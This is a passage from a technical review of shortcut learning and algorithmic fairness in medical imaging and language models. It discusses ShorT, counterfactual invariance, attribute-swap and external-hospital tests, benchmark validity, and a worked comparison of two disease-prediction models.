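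In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trace this to the conflict between independence and separation. Removing every trace of the attribute forces the predictions to satisfy independence, which conflicts with separation when disease rates differ between groups. Removing it only among people with the same label leads to separation instead. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) made an earlier version of this argument in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* They add that a model may have to treat similar patients differently to remove the attribute, as the third model does with equally visible shadows.

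Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on five standard tabular datasets about people or communities and on two chest X-ray tasks. They first discarded half of the positive cases in one group to increase the difference in outcome rates between groups. The table gives three of the seven results. The gap is the difference in error rates measured by equalized odds.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary model | All trace of the attribute removed | Removed among people with the same label |
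|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Dutch | AUC for the task | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | AUC for the task | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | Gap | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | AUC for the task | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Full removal widened the gap in four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed it in both X-ray tasks. Removal was less complete on the X-rays, where a probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 on the Dutch dataset. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods also left some of the information in place.

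For ShorT, this means that unfairness need not rise steadily with encoding. It may fall at first as a model loses excess information about age, then rise as the model loses information it needs. A rank correlation can miss this pattern. If five models with increasingly strong encoding had gaps of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, the correlation would be zero, although encoding mattered. The AUC cut-off gives some protection, since a model that has lost useful information may fall below it, as the third model in the invented example does. Plotting all the models would be safer.

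### Presence, size and absence

Brown and colleagues say that ShorT can show whether shortcut learning is present in a training setup, but not how strong it is. A rank correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, however small the movement. If separation fell from 0.002 to 0.001, dropping with every rise in age error, the correlation would be −1, but the disparity would have changed only from about 2% to 1% per decade. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* offers a measure of how strong shortcut learning is, but not of how unequal a model's errors are.

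The p-value has a different weakness, because it depends on how many models the tester trains. The effusion correlation of −0.224 would not have been significant with 50 models (p = 0.12), and the acne correlation of −0.177 would have been significant with 400 (p < 0.001). The reported p-values imply that about 115 models were used for effusion and 100 for acne. If the models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.39 to −0.04 for effusion and −0.36 to +0.02 for acne. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data give little reason to say that age encoding affects fairness for effusion but not for acne.

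To support a claim of no effect, a tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Askari and Golnari used one to study privacy, testing whether patients whose demographics a model encodes strongly are easier to identify as part of its training data. They accepted a correlation as equivalent to zero only if its whole 95% interval lay between −0.1 and +0.1, and they set a second limit on how much variation encoding could explain. The acne result and the balanced effusion result would both fail the first requirement. The effusion interval, about −0.07 to +0.29, does exclude all but a very weak correlation in the direction of a shortcut.

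Another problem with the acne test is that age encoding hardly changed over a wide middle range of gradient scales, as Brown and colleagues show in their supplement. We can learn little about the encoding's effect on fairness from an intervention that barely changes it. Brown and colleagues advise checking that the intervention works before calculating the correlation.

They also tried ShorT on artificial images. A network had to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, and a red or green square served as the sensitive attribute. ShorT reported a shortcut in 3 of 50 runs when colour and label were weakly linked, about the rate expected by chance, and in all 50 when the link was strong. The test can therefore detect strong shortcuts reliably. But colour had no legitimate connection to the digits, so the experiment does not show that ShorT can tell harmful use of an attribute from justified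 use.

### The choice of fairness measure

ShorT works with any fairness measure, but its result may depend on the measure used. For effusion, Brown and colleagues got similar results whether they measured independence, sufficiency, or the largest performance gap between four age groups. Results for other models may be less consistent.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, a preprint of *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied models that label X-rays as having no finding. Models with smaller gaps between age groups in the share of ill patients they called healthy tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well the scores match actual rates of disease (correlation −0.85). A tester who measured fairness by calibration might therefore find that stronger age encoding makes these models fairer.

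The gap in error rates also depends on the threshold. In the invented example, the model that uses age catches no effusions in younger patients at a threshold of 40%. At 30%, it flags everyone with a shadow and has equal error rates, although neither its scores nor its encoding of age has changed.

### What later studies found

Yang and colleagues confirmed the link between encoding and unfairness in another dataset, MIMIC-CXR. They trained models with varying settings, dropped those with an AUC below 0.7, and correlated the probe's AUC with the gap between two groups in how often disease was missed. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and cardiomegaly, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

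These correlations are stronger than most of those from ShorT, but the study design provides weaker evidence of causation. Yang and colleagues varied general training settings, such as the learning rate, not the encoding itself. A setting that made a model both encode the attribute more strongly and treat groups less equally would produce the same correlation. Gradient scaling targets the attribute more directly, although it can also remove signs of disease that overlap with signs of age.

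Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data and found that stronger encoding went with larger gaps. Brown and colleagues found little relation between the two, but they compared models trained on different data. A developer can therefore use a probe to help choose among candidate models for one task, but not to decide whether a single model is fair.

Askari and Golnari instead used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from the representations of CheXpert images. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model classifies patients with disease as healthy, and compared each group with the largest one. With representations from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the gap for patients under 40 fell from 0.167 to 0.054. With RAD-DINO, it fell from 0.136 to 0.101. The AUC for disease dropped by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

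The smaller improvement for RAD-DINO fits the idea that encoding contributes to the gap. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still predict age from RAD-DINO's representations with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for BiomedCLIP, and the disease classifiers, which were also nonlinear, may have used this remaining information. But the researchers erased all three attributes at once, so they cannot attribute the change to age alone, and their confidence intervals rest on only three random seeds. Erasure also reversed BiomedCLIP's gap for patients aged 80 and over, from −0.027 to +0.035. The model had missed these patients less often than the comparison group, and after erasure it missed them more often.

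Both models encoded sex more strongly than age or race, but the gap between men and women was close to zero before and after erasure. This supports Brown and colleagues' view that strong encoding does not necessarily make a model unfair.

### Choosing a remedy

A positive ShorT result does not settle how to repair the model. Brown and colleagues found that balancing the training data by age made effusion models fairer without lowering AUC. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) cautions against expecting the same result elsewhere. Balancing does not simply delete an arrow from the causal diagram, and it can produce data that do not fit any version of the intended diagram. It may also work badly when combined with other methods of removing the dependence. The paper recommends choosing a remedy based on the application's causal diagram instead of balancing by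 default.

The opposite risk with gradient reversal is that a developer will apply it too strongly. Parikh and colleagues found that all their ordinary models encoded the attribute more strongly than accurate prediction required, so reducing the encoding was worthwhile. They recommend keeping the smallest amount of encoding that still allows accurate, robust and fair predictions. The best model from a ShorT run may therefore be one that encodes age moderately, not the one from which age is hardest to predict.

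## Testing with a changed attribute or a changed population

ShorT requires a tester to train many versions of a model. A tester who has only the finished model can change its inputs instead. The tester can change a person's sensitive attribute and see whether the prediction changes, or run the model on a population where the attribute relates differently to the label.

A tester may need both tests because they can reveal different faults. Eisenstein, crediting Schwartz and Stanovsky with the same observation, distinguishes correlations that are not causal from correlations that are not robust. Changing the attribute can reveal that a model relies on the first kind, and changing the population can reveal that it relies on the second. For example, replacing the word "gay" in a harmless comment can expose the reliance of the toxicity models described earlier on that word, but testing them on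 new comments would not, because the correlation persists there.

Eisenstein argues that non-causal correlations are unlikely to be robust. When the setting changes, usually only a few of the mechanisms behind the data change, and in language, word frequencies change more readily than word meanings. For example, a new group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. The toxicity models show that this is only a tendency.

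### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the attribute test an exact form. Write X for the model's input, f(X) for its prediction, and X(a) for the input that would have arisen if the attribute had been a, with everything that the attribute does not affect left as it was. The model is counterfactually invariant if

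f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

apart from cases that have probability zero.

Kusner and colleagues had introduced a similar idea, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. Their definition requires each prediction for a person with given features to be as likely as it would have been if the person's sensitive attribute had been different. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the two definitions are equivalent. The person's features determine the model's actual prediction, so the probabilities can match only if changing the attribute would leave that prediction unchanged.

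The definition is too strict when the attribute is a real risk factor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 younger patients have effusion and that another 100 would have it if they were older. Making all 1,000 older would change how their skeletons look and also put fluid in 100 more chests. A model that detected effusion perfectly would then flag 200 patients instead of 100, so it would not be invariant. A more useful definition requires the same prediction for an older and a younger version of the same patient when the disease is the same in both. But the correct risk estimates in the faint shadow example differ by age, so they would fail even this definition.

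### Which independence to check

No dataset contains the same person with two different ages, so a tester can't check the definition directly against ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues instead look for a consequence of invariance that a tester can check with such data. For a sensitive attribute, this consequence is one of two fairness criteria, independence or separation, depending on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

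In their first example, a model reads a product review and predicts how many readers will vote it helpful. The text influences the votes, so the input causes the label. The attribute is the reviewer's sentiment, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. In their second example, a model reads a film review and predicts the star rating. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. The attribute is the film's genre, and replacing a comedy actor's name with a romance actor's should not change the prediction.

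Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model must satisfy:

- separation, if the label causes the input;
- independence, if the input causes the label and selection into the dataset depends on neither the attribute nor the label, although the two may have a common cause;
- separation, if the input causes the label, the attribute and the label have no common cause, and their association is "purely spurious", although selection may have created it.

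An association is purely spurious if, given the attribute and the part of the input it does not affect, the rest of the input provides no more information about the label.

An example with invented numbers shows why the direction matters. Among 1,000 product reviews, 500 are of books, of which 400 are positive, and 500 are of shoes, of which 200 are positive. For each product, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are clearly written. Readers vote a review helpful if it is clear or if it is about a book. A model that predicts "helpful" for every clear review, and for no others, ignores sentiment. It predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies independence. But of the reviews that readers found helpful, it identifies 300 of 500 positive ones and 200 of 250 negative ones, so it fails separation. The rates differ because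 helpful negative reviews are less likely than helpful positive ones to be about books, so a larger share of them are clear.

In the film review example, suppose 60% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews are favourable because comedy fans rate all films more highly. Suppose also that, in both genres, a model recognizes 90% of favourable reviews and mislabels 10% of unfavourable ones as favourable. The model then satisfies separation but not independence.

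| Model that ignores the attribute | Positive predictions, all reviews | Positive predictions, reviews with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, positive / negative reviews | 50% / 50% | 60% / 80% |
| Film rating, comedy / horror | 58% / 42% | 90% / 90% |

A tester who checked the wrong criterion would reject both models. Veitch and colleagues also use the criteria as penalties during training, and warn that the wrong penalty may fail to make a model invariant or may remove more information than necessary. They suggest that a developer could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic aim and use the causal structure to choose between independence and separation, but they leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

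In medical imaging, the disease usually produces the appearance, which suggests testing for separation. However, the diagram behind that result links the attribute and the label through a common cause or selection. If age itself causes the disease and nothing else links them, a more general result by Fawkes and Evans implies that full invariance requires independence. The weaker version of invariance, which holds the disease fixed, then implies separation. Anyone testing a medical model therefore needs to decide whether age causes the disease before choosing which criterion to check.

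### Passing the check does not show invariance

A model that fails the right check is not invariant, but passing does not prove invariance. Fawkes and Evans show this in the simplest case, where the attribute and the outcome are both binary. For example, if the attribute is age (older or younger) and the outcome is whether a model flags a patient, there are four kinds of patient: those the model would flag at either age, at neither age, only if they were older, and only if they were younger.

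Suppose the model flags half of each age group, and that no common cause or selection links age to anything else that matters. The model may flag half of the patients whatever their age and never flag the other half, so changing a patient's age never changes the prediction. Or it may flag half only if they are older and the other half only if they are younger, so changing the age always changes the prediction. The observed rates are the same in both cases. Lower rates narrow the range of possibilities. If the model flags 20% of each group, changing age can change the prediction for at most 40% of patients. But that limit comes from the rates, and Fawkes and Evans prove that passing independence checks sets no limit of its own.

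The same can be true of single words. In a toy model by Eisenstein, reviewers negate the verb equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews. The word "isn't" alone therefore doesn't help predict a reviewer's opinion, but replacing "is" with "isn't" in "the pizza is delicious" reverses the opinion.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that when all variables are discrete, invariant models almost always use only features that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every feature, invariant models almost always make the same prediction for everyone. In one exception they give, a feature starts at 0 or 1 at random and goes up by 2 when the attribute is present. A model could safely use whether the feature is odd or even, because the attribute does not change that. Such separation is rare among possible causal models, and we should not assume it for the traces of age on an X-ray.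 The proof does not cover continuous variables, so it does not rule out useful invariant models for images.

### Changing the attribute in a text

Testers can test text models more directly by rewriting the input and running the model again. The rewritten text is not quite X(a), which would include every consequence of a different attribute. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a job application leaves the name of a men's sports team unchanged. A swap therefore tests only whether the model responds to the mention of the attribute, which is closest to a direct effect.

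*MedQA-MM* takes 302 exam questions that mention race, sex, occupation or some other social detail, and deletes or generalizes the detail where this leaves the right answer unchanged. It tests 17 model configurations ten times on each version. In three of the four model families, average accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. It fell by 1.3 points in the fourth, Qwen3.5, and by 3.1 points in that family's smallest model.

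An average near zero can hide changes in both directions. The researchers therefore had a language model read the explanation given with each answer, and counted how often an explanation used the removed detail and the answer went from right to wrong after the removal. This happened in 69 of 372 cases (18.5%) for race, ethnicity or origin, and in 4 of 33 (12.1%) for sex, gender and reproductive details. These figures count only changes from right to wrong, so they are not flip rates. They also include some changes that happen by chance. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time, whichever version it gets, will go from right to wrong in 16% of pairs of runs.

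In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a true swap test. They asked language models to predict whether a person had judged a news claim true or false. The prompt described the person by one attribute, such as whether they had completed high school. The researchers then replaced the attribute with its opposite, kept the claim the same, and measured the flip rate, which is the share of predictions that changed.

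They repeated the test on a balanced set of claims, for which the two groups had given the same mix of answers, so knowing the attribute could not help. Each table entry gives the flip rate on the original data and then on the balanced set.

| Model | Gender | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% / 2.4% | 0.1% / 2.8% | 0.6% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.4% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 0% | 2.0% / 0% |
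| DeepSeek-7B | 5.9% / 7.1% | 9.7% / 2.8% | 22.9% / 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8% / 8.3% | 10.5% / 13.9% | 32.5% / 33.3% |

The models differ greatly, so a flip rate describes one model and not language models in general. All four models are also small. The balanced rates are imprecise. The education set seems to have had only 36 cases, so 33.3% would be 12 flips, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 50%.

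One result from Mistral-7B counts against judging reliance by a model's explanations, as *MedQA-MM* partly does. All 36 of the model's explanations for that balanced set mentioned education, but none of its predictions flipped. One explanation, for instance, was that a person who had not completed their education was less likely to have the knowledge to judge.

### Why a flip may reflect a real association

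Suppose that 60% of people who finished high school judge a claim false, compared with 40% of those who did not. The best yes-or-no prediction is then "false" for a person from the first group and "true" for a person from the second, so the best possible predictor would change its prediction every time a tester swapped the attribute.

Borah and colleagues accept that flips on the original data may reflect real differences between groups, and they treat flips on the balanced set as better evidence of a shortcut. This is reasonable, but they chose the balanced set's claims because the groups happened to agree on them. A model that has learned a real average difference will apply it to these exceptions too. A high flip rate on the balanced set therefore shows that the model uses the attribute where it does not help, but not that the association is false elsewhere.

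Accuracy helps to interpret flipped predictions. Borah and colleagues also fine-tuned several models and then removed or altered the suspected shortcut in the input. For one model, this changed 11.0% of predictions and lowered accuracy by 10.3 percentage points, so nearly every changed prediction went from right to wrong. Either the feature carried real information about these people, or the model performed badly on an unfamiliar prompt format. Flips that left accuracy unchanged would have been better evidence that the association was useless.

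The same caution applies to medical questions, because changing the patient's sex should change the estimated risk of breast cancer. *MedQA-MM* treats a demographic fact as valid evidence in one question and a possible shortcut in another. Medical experts reviewed 50 of the questions from which the researchers had removed social details and judged all the edits valid.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is fair, either. Borah and colleagues point out that swapping an attribute leaves in place the beliefs and other details that correlate with it, and a model can pick up the attribute's effects through these.

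### Testing at other hospitals

A tester cannot easily alter an X-ray to make the patient older, but can try the model on other patients. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance gives some protection in a new population. They assume that the causal relationships and the overall rate of the label stay the same, and that only a common cause or the selection of cases changes. If the label causes the input, the invariant model with the lowest average error in training is also the best invariant model in the new population. If the input causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions, including a purely spurious association. The result compares invariant models only with one another, so a model that uses the attribute may still be more accurate in the new population.

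Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the 2024 *Nature Medicine* version of Yang and colleagues' study, uses public collections in which effusion appears in 20.0% of X-rays from Boston, 38.6% from Stanford, 7.5% from Hanoi and 5.9% from Alicante.

The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex together with race), six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, again measuring unfairness by the gap in missed disease.

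On the Boston data, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points for some labels. Training methods that counteract demographic shortcuts worked well on this data. For the enlarged heart label, ordinary models had an age gap of about 20 points, and some of these methods closed it while keeping a similar AUC.

The improvement did not reliably carry over to the other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness did not carry over as consistently. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so in the latter case models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had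 a positive correlation below 0.5.

A model trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no finding wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy about equally often when tested there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The two collections differed significantly in almost everything the researchers measured, including the images and the rates of disease. Any of these differences could affect women more than men, so the gap need not come from a shortcut based on sex.

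They also asked how a developer with data from one hospital should choose a model for other hospitals. They compared several selection rules among models with adequate AUC, across 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This is useful advice, but the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ exaggerates the evidence. A rank test on 42 combinations could not produce a p-value that small, so the researchers presumably applied it to their 1,000 random resamples of the results, and drawing more resamples would shrink the p-value without adding evidence.

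*On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, an abstract, also reports that corrections often failed to transfer to five external hospitals. It raises the question of whether removing such shortcuts is beneficial at all. According to the *Nature Medicine* paper, where an attribute is a cause of the disease, as sex is for breast cancer, a model's reliance on it should match the true causal effect.

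External tests that only compare results between hospitals can also miss a gap between patient groups that is the same at every hospital. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one model underdiagnosed groups such as women, younger patients and Black patients across five international collections, and that its disparities were larger than those of radiologists.

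### Populations built to break the correlation

Researchers can build a test population in which relying on the attribute leads a model to wrong predictions, instead of looking for a suitable hospital. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) did this with brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition. In the biased training sets, one sex was over-represented among the patients and the other among the healthy people. The test sets reversed this imbalance. The researchers compared the resulting models with baseline models whose training and test sets had the same proportions.

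Performance fell markedly in both sex experiments, especially on scans from people with Alzheimer's disease. Performance generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, as it would if the models had used sex. The drop was smaller in the race experiment. The collection had scans from only 85 Black participants for training and testing a race classifier, and the researchers could not make the imbalance in the diagnosis experiment as severe for race as for sex. They say more data is needed on race.

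They also looked for the shortcut in the brain itself. For each model, they ranked brain regions by how much they contributed to its predictions. They subtracted the baseline model's ranking from the biased model's ranking, and also from the ranking of a model trained to predict sex or race. They then calculated the correlation between the two differences:

| | First sex experiment | Second sex experiment | Race experiment |
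|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| SwinTransformer | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than the drop in performance, because both differences contain the baseline ranking and would correlate at about 0.5 even if the three rankings were unrelated. Pearson's ratios with a shared denominator had the same problem. The researchers also ran a test that allowed for the shared ranking, and it was significant in three of the six cases. One of these was the race experiment with a correlation of 0.08, which is hard to interpret.

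The experiment shows that these networks will use sex when the training data make it useful enough. It does not show whether, or how much, a model trained on an ordinary mix of patients uses it. The conclusion also depends on the reversed test set. In an invented training population, half the people are older and half are younger, and 80% of the older people and 20% of the younger people have a disease. A sign on the scan is present in 70% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. One model predicts the disease from the sign, and another predicts it from age alone.

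| People with the disease in the test population, older / younger | Accuracy using the sign | Accuracy using age |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20%, as in training | 70% | 80% |
| 70% / 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% / 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 20% / 80%, reversed | 70% | 20% |

Under the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, which requires a failure to transfer, the age model has a shortcut in the last two rows. In the first row it is the better model, and no model using only these two clues could be more accurate. A tester can therefore get either verdict by choosing the population. The verdict also depends on the population under the rule that a path is legitimate if it would remain where the model will be used.

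Testing on a reversed population is a good way to find out whether a model uses an attribute at all, since even moderate use will lower its accuracy. It is a poor guide to harm if no such population exists, and no clinic has patients among whom Alzheimer's disease becomes rarer with age. To judge whether a model is safe to use, a tester should draw the test population from the place where the model will be used, and report how the attribute and the disease are related there.

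### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

The choice of population also affects which remedies look best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares published results for 22 training methods on standard datasets. Researchers rank the methods by accuracy on the worst group, which amounts to testing on a population of that group alone. The best method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. Even Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most popular benchmarks, gave only mildly similar results.

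The paper sets three requirements for a useful benchmark. An ordinary model should do worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And benchmarks that are hard for the same reason should rank methods alike. To check the last requirement, the researchers measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log(L_reweighted / L_ordinary)

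Here L is the probability a model assigns to the correct labels in the worst group. The reweighted model is trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages reliance on the correlation. A high K means that this reweighting helps the worst group a great deal.

K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.35 for the chest X-rays of CheXpert and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Something other than the spurious correlation therefore makes NICO++ hard, which helps to explain why a method that does well on Waterbirds has no advantage there. The ImageNetBG benchmark failed all three requirements. The standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 percentage points, compared with 31.5 for CheXpert, so it had no real worst group.

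The researchers advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use whichever method does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their trials, this gave the best or tied-best result on five of eight datasets. The gains were often small. For example, on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, accuracy for the worst region was 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method that was best on average.

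The benchmark closest to CheXpert was Citybirds, an artificial set of birds pasted onto urban and rural backgrounds. The best method on Citybirds reached 74.0% on the worst CheXpert group, compared with 71.8% for the method that was best on average across all benchmarks. A bird benchmark can therefore help researchers choose a method for X-rays, but they must judge separately what an X-ray model should ignore. K measures how much a correlation hurts the worst group, and it would be the same whether or not using that correlation was justified.

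## Judging one model under each definition

Two people can agree on every number about a model and still disagree about whether it has a shortcut. This section uses a constructed example with simple arithmetic, so that only the choice of definition is in dispute.

### Two models for one disease

A hospital has 2,000 patients, half of them older and half younger. A disease affects 40% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones. In both age groups, a clinical sign appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of patients without it.

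Of the 1,000 older patients, 400 are ill and 600 are healthy. The sign is present in 320 of the ill patients and 120 of the healthy ones, so an older patient with the sign has the disease with probability 320 / 440, or 0.727. The other three probabilities are calculated the same way.

| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, with the sign | 320 | 120 | 0.727 |
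| Older, without it | 80 | 480 | 0.143 |
| Younger, with the sign | 80 | 180 | 0.308 |
| Younger, without it | 20 | 720 | 0.027 |

Model A ignores age and flags everyone with the sign. Model B also uses age, and uses it optimally: its scores are the four probabilities in the table. It flags anyone with a score above 50%, which means only older patients with the sign. (Both are new models, unrelated to the Models A and B that illustrated the fairness criteria.)

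| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| True positive rate, older / younger | 80% / 80% | 80% / 0% |
| False positive rate, older / younger | 20% / 20% | 20% / 0% |
| Missed cases | 100 | 180 |
| False alarms | 300 | 120 |

The models disagree only about the 260 younger patients with the sign. Model B flags none of them, which avoids 180 false alarms but misses 80 more cases. This makes it more accurate overall, but it finds no disease in younger patients.

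*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation label shift, meaning that the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. It shows that any model that ignores the group then satisfies separation, however good or bad the model is. Even a model that flagged only patients without the sign would have equal error rates, catching 20% of cases in each group. Equal error rates are therefore no evidence that Model A is good. Model A's best risk estimate for anyone with the sign is 57%, which is wrong for both age groups. Model B gets both risks right but violates separation.

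Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating causal assumptions next to any results by group, and checking whether a known difference between the groups explains a gap in those results. Model A flags 44% of older patients and 26% of younger ones. If an analyst reweights the patients so that 25% of each group are ill, Model A flags 35% of both groups, so disease rates explain the whole difference. With the same reweighting, Model B flags 35% of the older group and still none of the younger. Reweighting by Model B's own scores would be useless because each score occurs in only one age group, which leaves no patients in the other group to compare.

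### Seven verdicts on Model B

| Definition or test | Is age a shortcut in Model B? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Excess reliance | No | How bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm |
| Counterfactual invariance | It objects to the use of age | Nothing further |
| Matched test | Yes | Nothing further |
| Failure to transfer | Undecided | Disease rates where the hospital will use the model |
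| Irrelevance to the task | Undecided | What the task is |
| Legitimacy of the path | Undecided | Why older patients have more disease in these data |
| Performance and fairness | Undecided | Whether five points of accuracy are considerable |

**Excess reliance.** Hermann and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature over an even spread of n inputs:

reliance = (2/n) × (|Σ ŷs| − |Σ ŷc|)

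Here ŷ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The variable s is +1 if the suspected shortcut indicates disease and −1 if it doesn't, and c is defined the same way for the core feature. Let s be age and c be the sign, and take one patient of each of the four kinds. Model B flags one patient, so both sums are 1 and its reliance is 0. Model A flags two, so the sums are 0 for age and 2 for the sign, and its reliance is −1. Shortcut bias is a model's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. Model B is the optimal classifier, so its shortcut bias is 0. Model A's is −1 because it relies on age less than the optimal classifier does.

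This verdict depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If a missed case is r times as bad, the hospital should flag anyone whose risk is above 1 / (1 + r). Model B's decisions are optimal for any r between 0.375 and 2.25. In that range, younger patients would be better off with no model than with Model A, which gives them 180 false alarms for 80 cases found. For any r between 2.25 and 6, the hospital should flag everyone with the sign. Model A's decisions are then optimal, and Model B has a shortcut bias of +1 if it keeps its 50% threshold. The hospital could correct this without retraining by lowering the threshold to 30%, where Model B flags the same patients as Model A.

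**Counterfactual invariance.** Model B fails this definition because its decision for a patient with the sign would change if a tester changed the patient's age and held everything else fixed. This would flip the decisions for all 700 patients with the sign, or 35% of all decisions. Model A's decisions would not change, as long as the tester also held the disease fixed. Model B's unequal error rates are enough to establish its failure in this case. The failure shows that Model B depends on age, but not whether that dependence is spurious, which Veitch and colleagues call a "problem-specific judgement".

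**The matched test.** The 500 ill and 1,500 healthy patients form 750,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Counting ties as half, Model B ranks the ill patient higher in 648,000 of them, an AUC of 0.864. If an analyst keeps only one healthy patient from the same age group for each ill patient, the AUC falls to 0.80. Age would not help a classifier retrained on the matched patients, so erasing it would not reduce that classifier's performance. Model B's reliance on age would therefore be a shortcut under Sharma's rule.

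Model B looks even worse on the score-only checks. Among healthy patients, the rank correlation between its score and age is 0.62, whereas the highest value for any of Sharma's models was 0.50, after fine-tuning on a small set of retinal photographs. The comparison is rough because age has only two values here. Still, it shows that a model whose risk estimates are all correct can have a higher correlation with age than models that probably learned an association created by how patients were recruited.

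**Failure to transfer.** Suppose the hospital sells both models to another hospital, where 25% of each age group has the disease. Model A still classifies 80% of patients correctly. Model B classifies 80% of the older patients and 75% of the younger ones correctly, or 77.5% overall. In this population, age adds no predictive information beyond the sign, so age is spurious by Tanaka and colleagues' formula, and Model B has learned a shortcut.

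Model B is more accurate than Model A wherever fewer than 20% of younger patients are ill. Both models are right about 80% of older patients whatever the disease rate, but Model B is right about every healthy younger patient and wrong about every ill one. Near the 20% threshold, the two versions of the transfer definition disagree. If 28% of older patients and 22% of younger patients are ill, age still adds some information, so the formula doesn't count age as spurious. But Model B's accuracy is 79%, and Geirhos and colleagues, who define a shortcut by poor performance under new conditions, would have some reason to object to that result.

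**Relevance and legitimacy.** Under the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, age is a shortcut only if it is irrelevant to Model B's task. If the task is to estimate risk, age is relevant. Legitimacy depends on whether the 40% and the 10% reflect a real effect of ageing or the clinic's referral habits. The tables can't settle this, because their numbers would be the same in either case.

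For a fair path, Jones and colleagues suggest ordinary training for accuracy, which leads to Model B. They also suggest measuring bias with metrics that take the existing data as the standard, such as equal true positive rates, which Model B fails by 80 points. These suggestions conflict under label shift, because an analyst who follows both will build a model and then judge it biased. Someone who has judged the path legitimate would do better to check whether the risk estimates are right in each age group.

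**Performance and fairness.** Using age clearly affects fairness, so Brown and colleagues would ask whether it also improves performance considerably. Model B makes 100 fewer errors than Model A among 2,000 patients, and its AUC is 0.064 higher. Whether the improvement is considerable depends partly on how the user measures performance. If the user averages the accuracy among ill patients and the accuracy among healthy ones, Model A scores 80% and Model B 78%. By that measure, age doesn't improve performance, so it is a shortcut however the user reads "considerably".

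Model B would have an advantage if the hospital could follow up only 440 patients. If the hospital chose them at random from everyone with the sign, it would find about 251 cases, 50 of them in younger patients. It would find 320 cases, all in older patients, by following up the 440 patients Model B flags.

### A short reporting form

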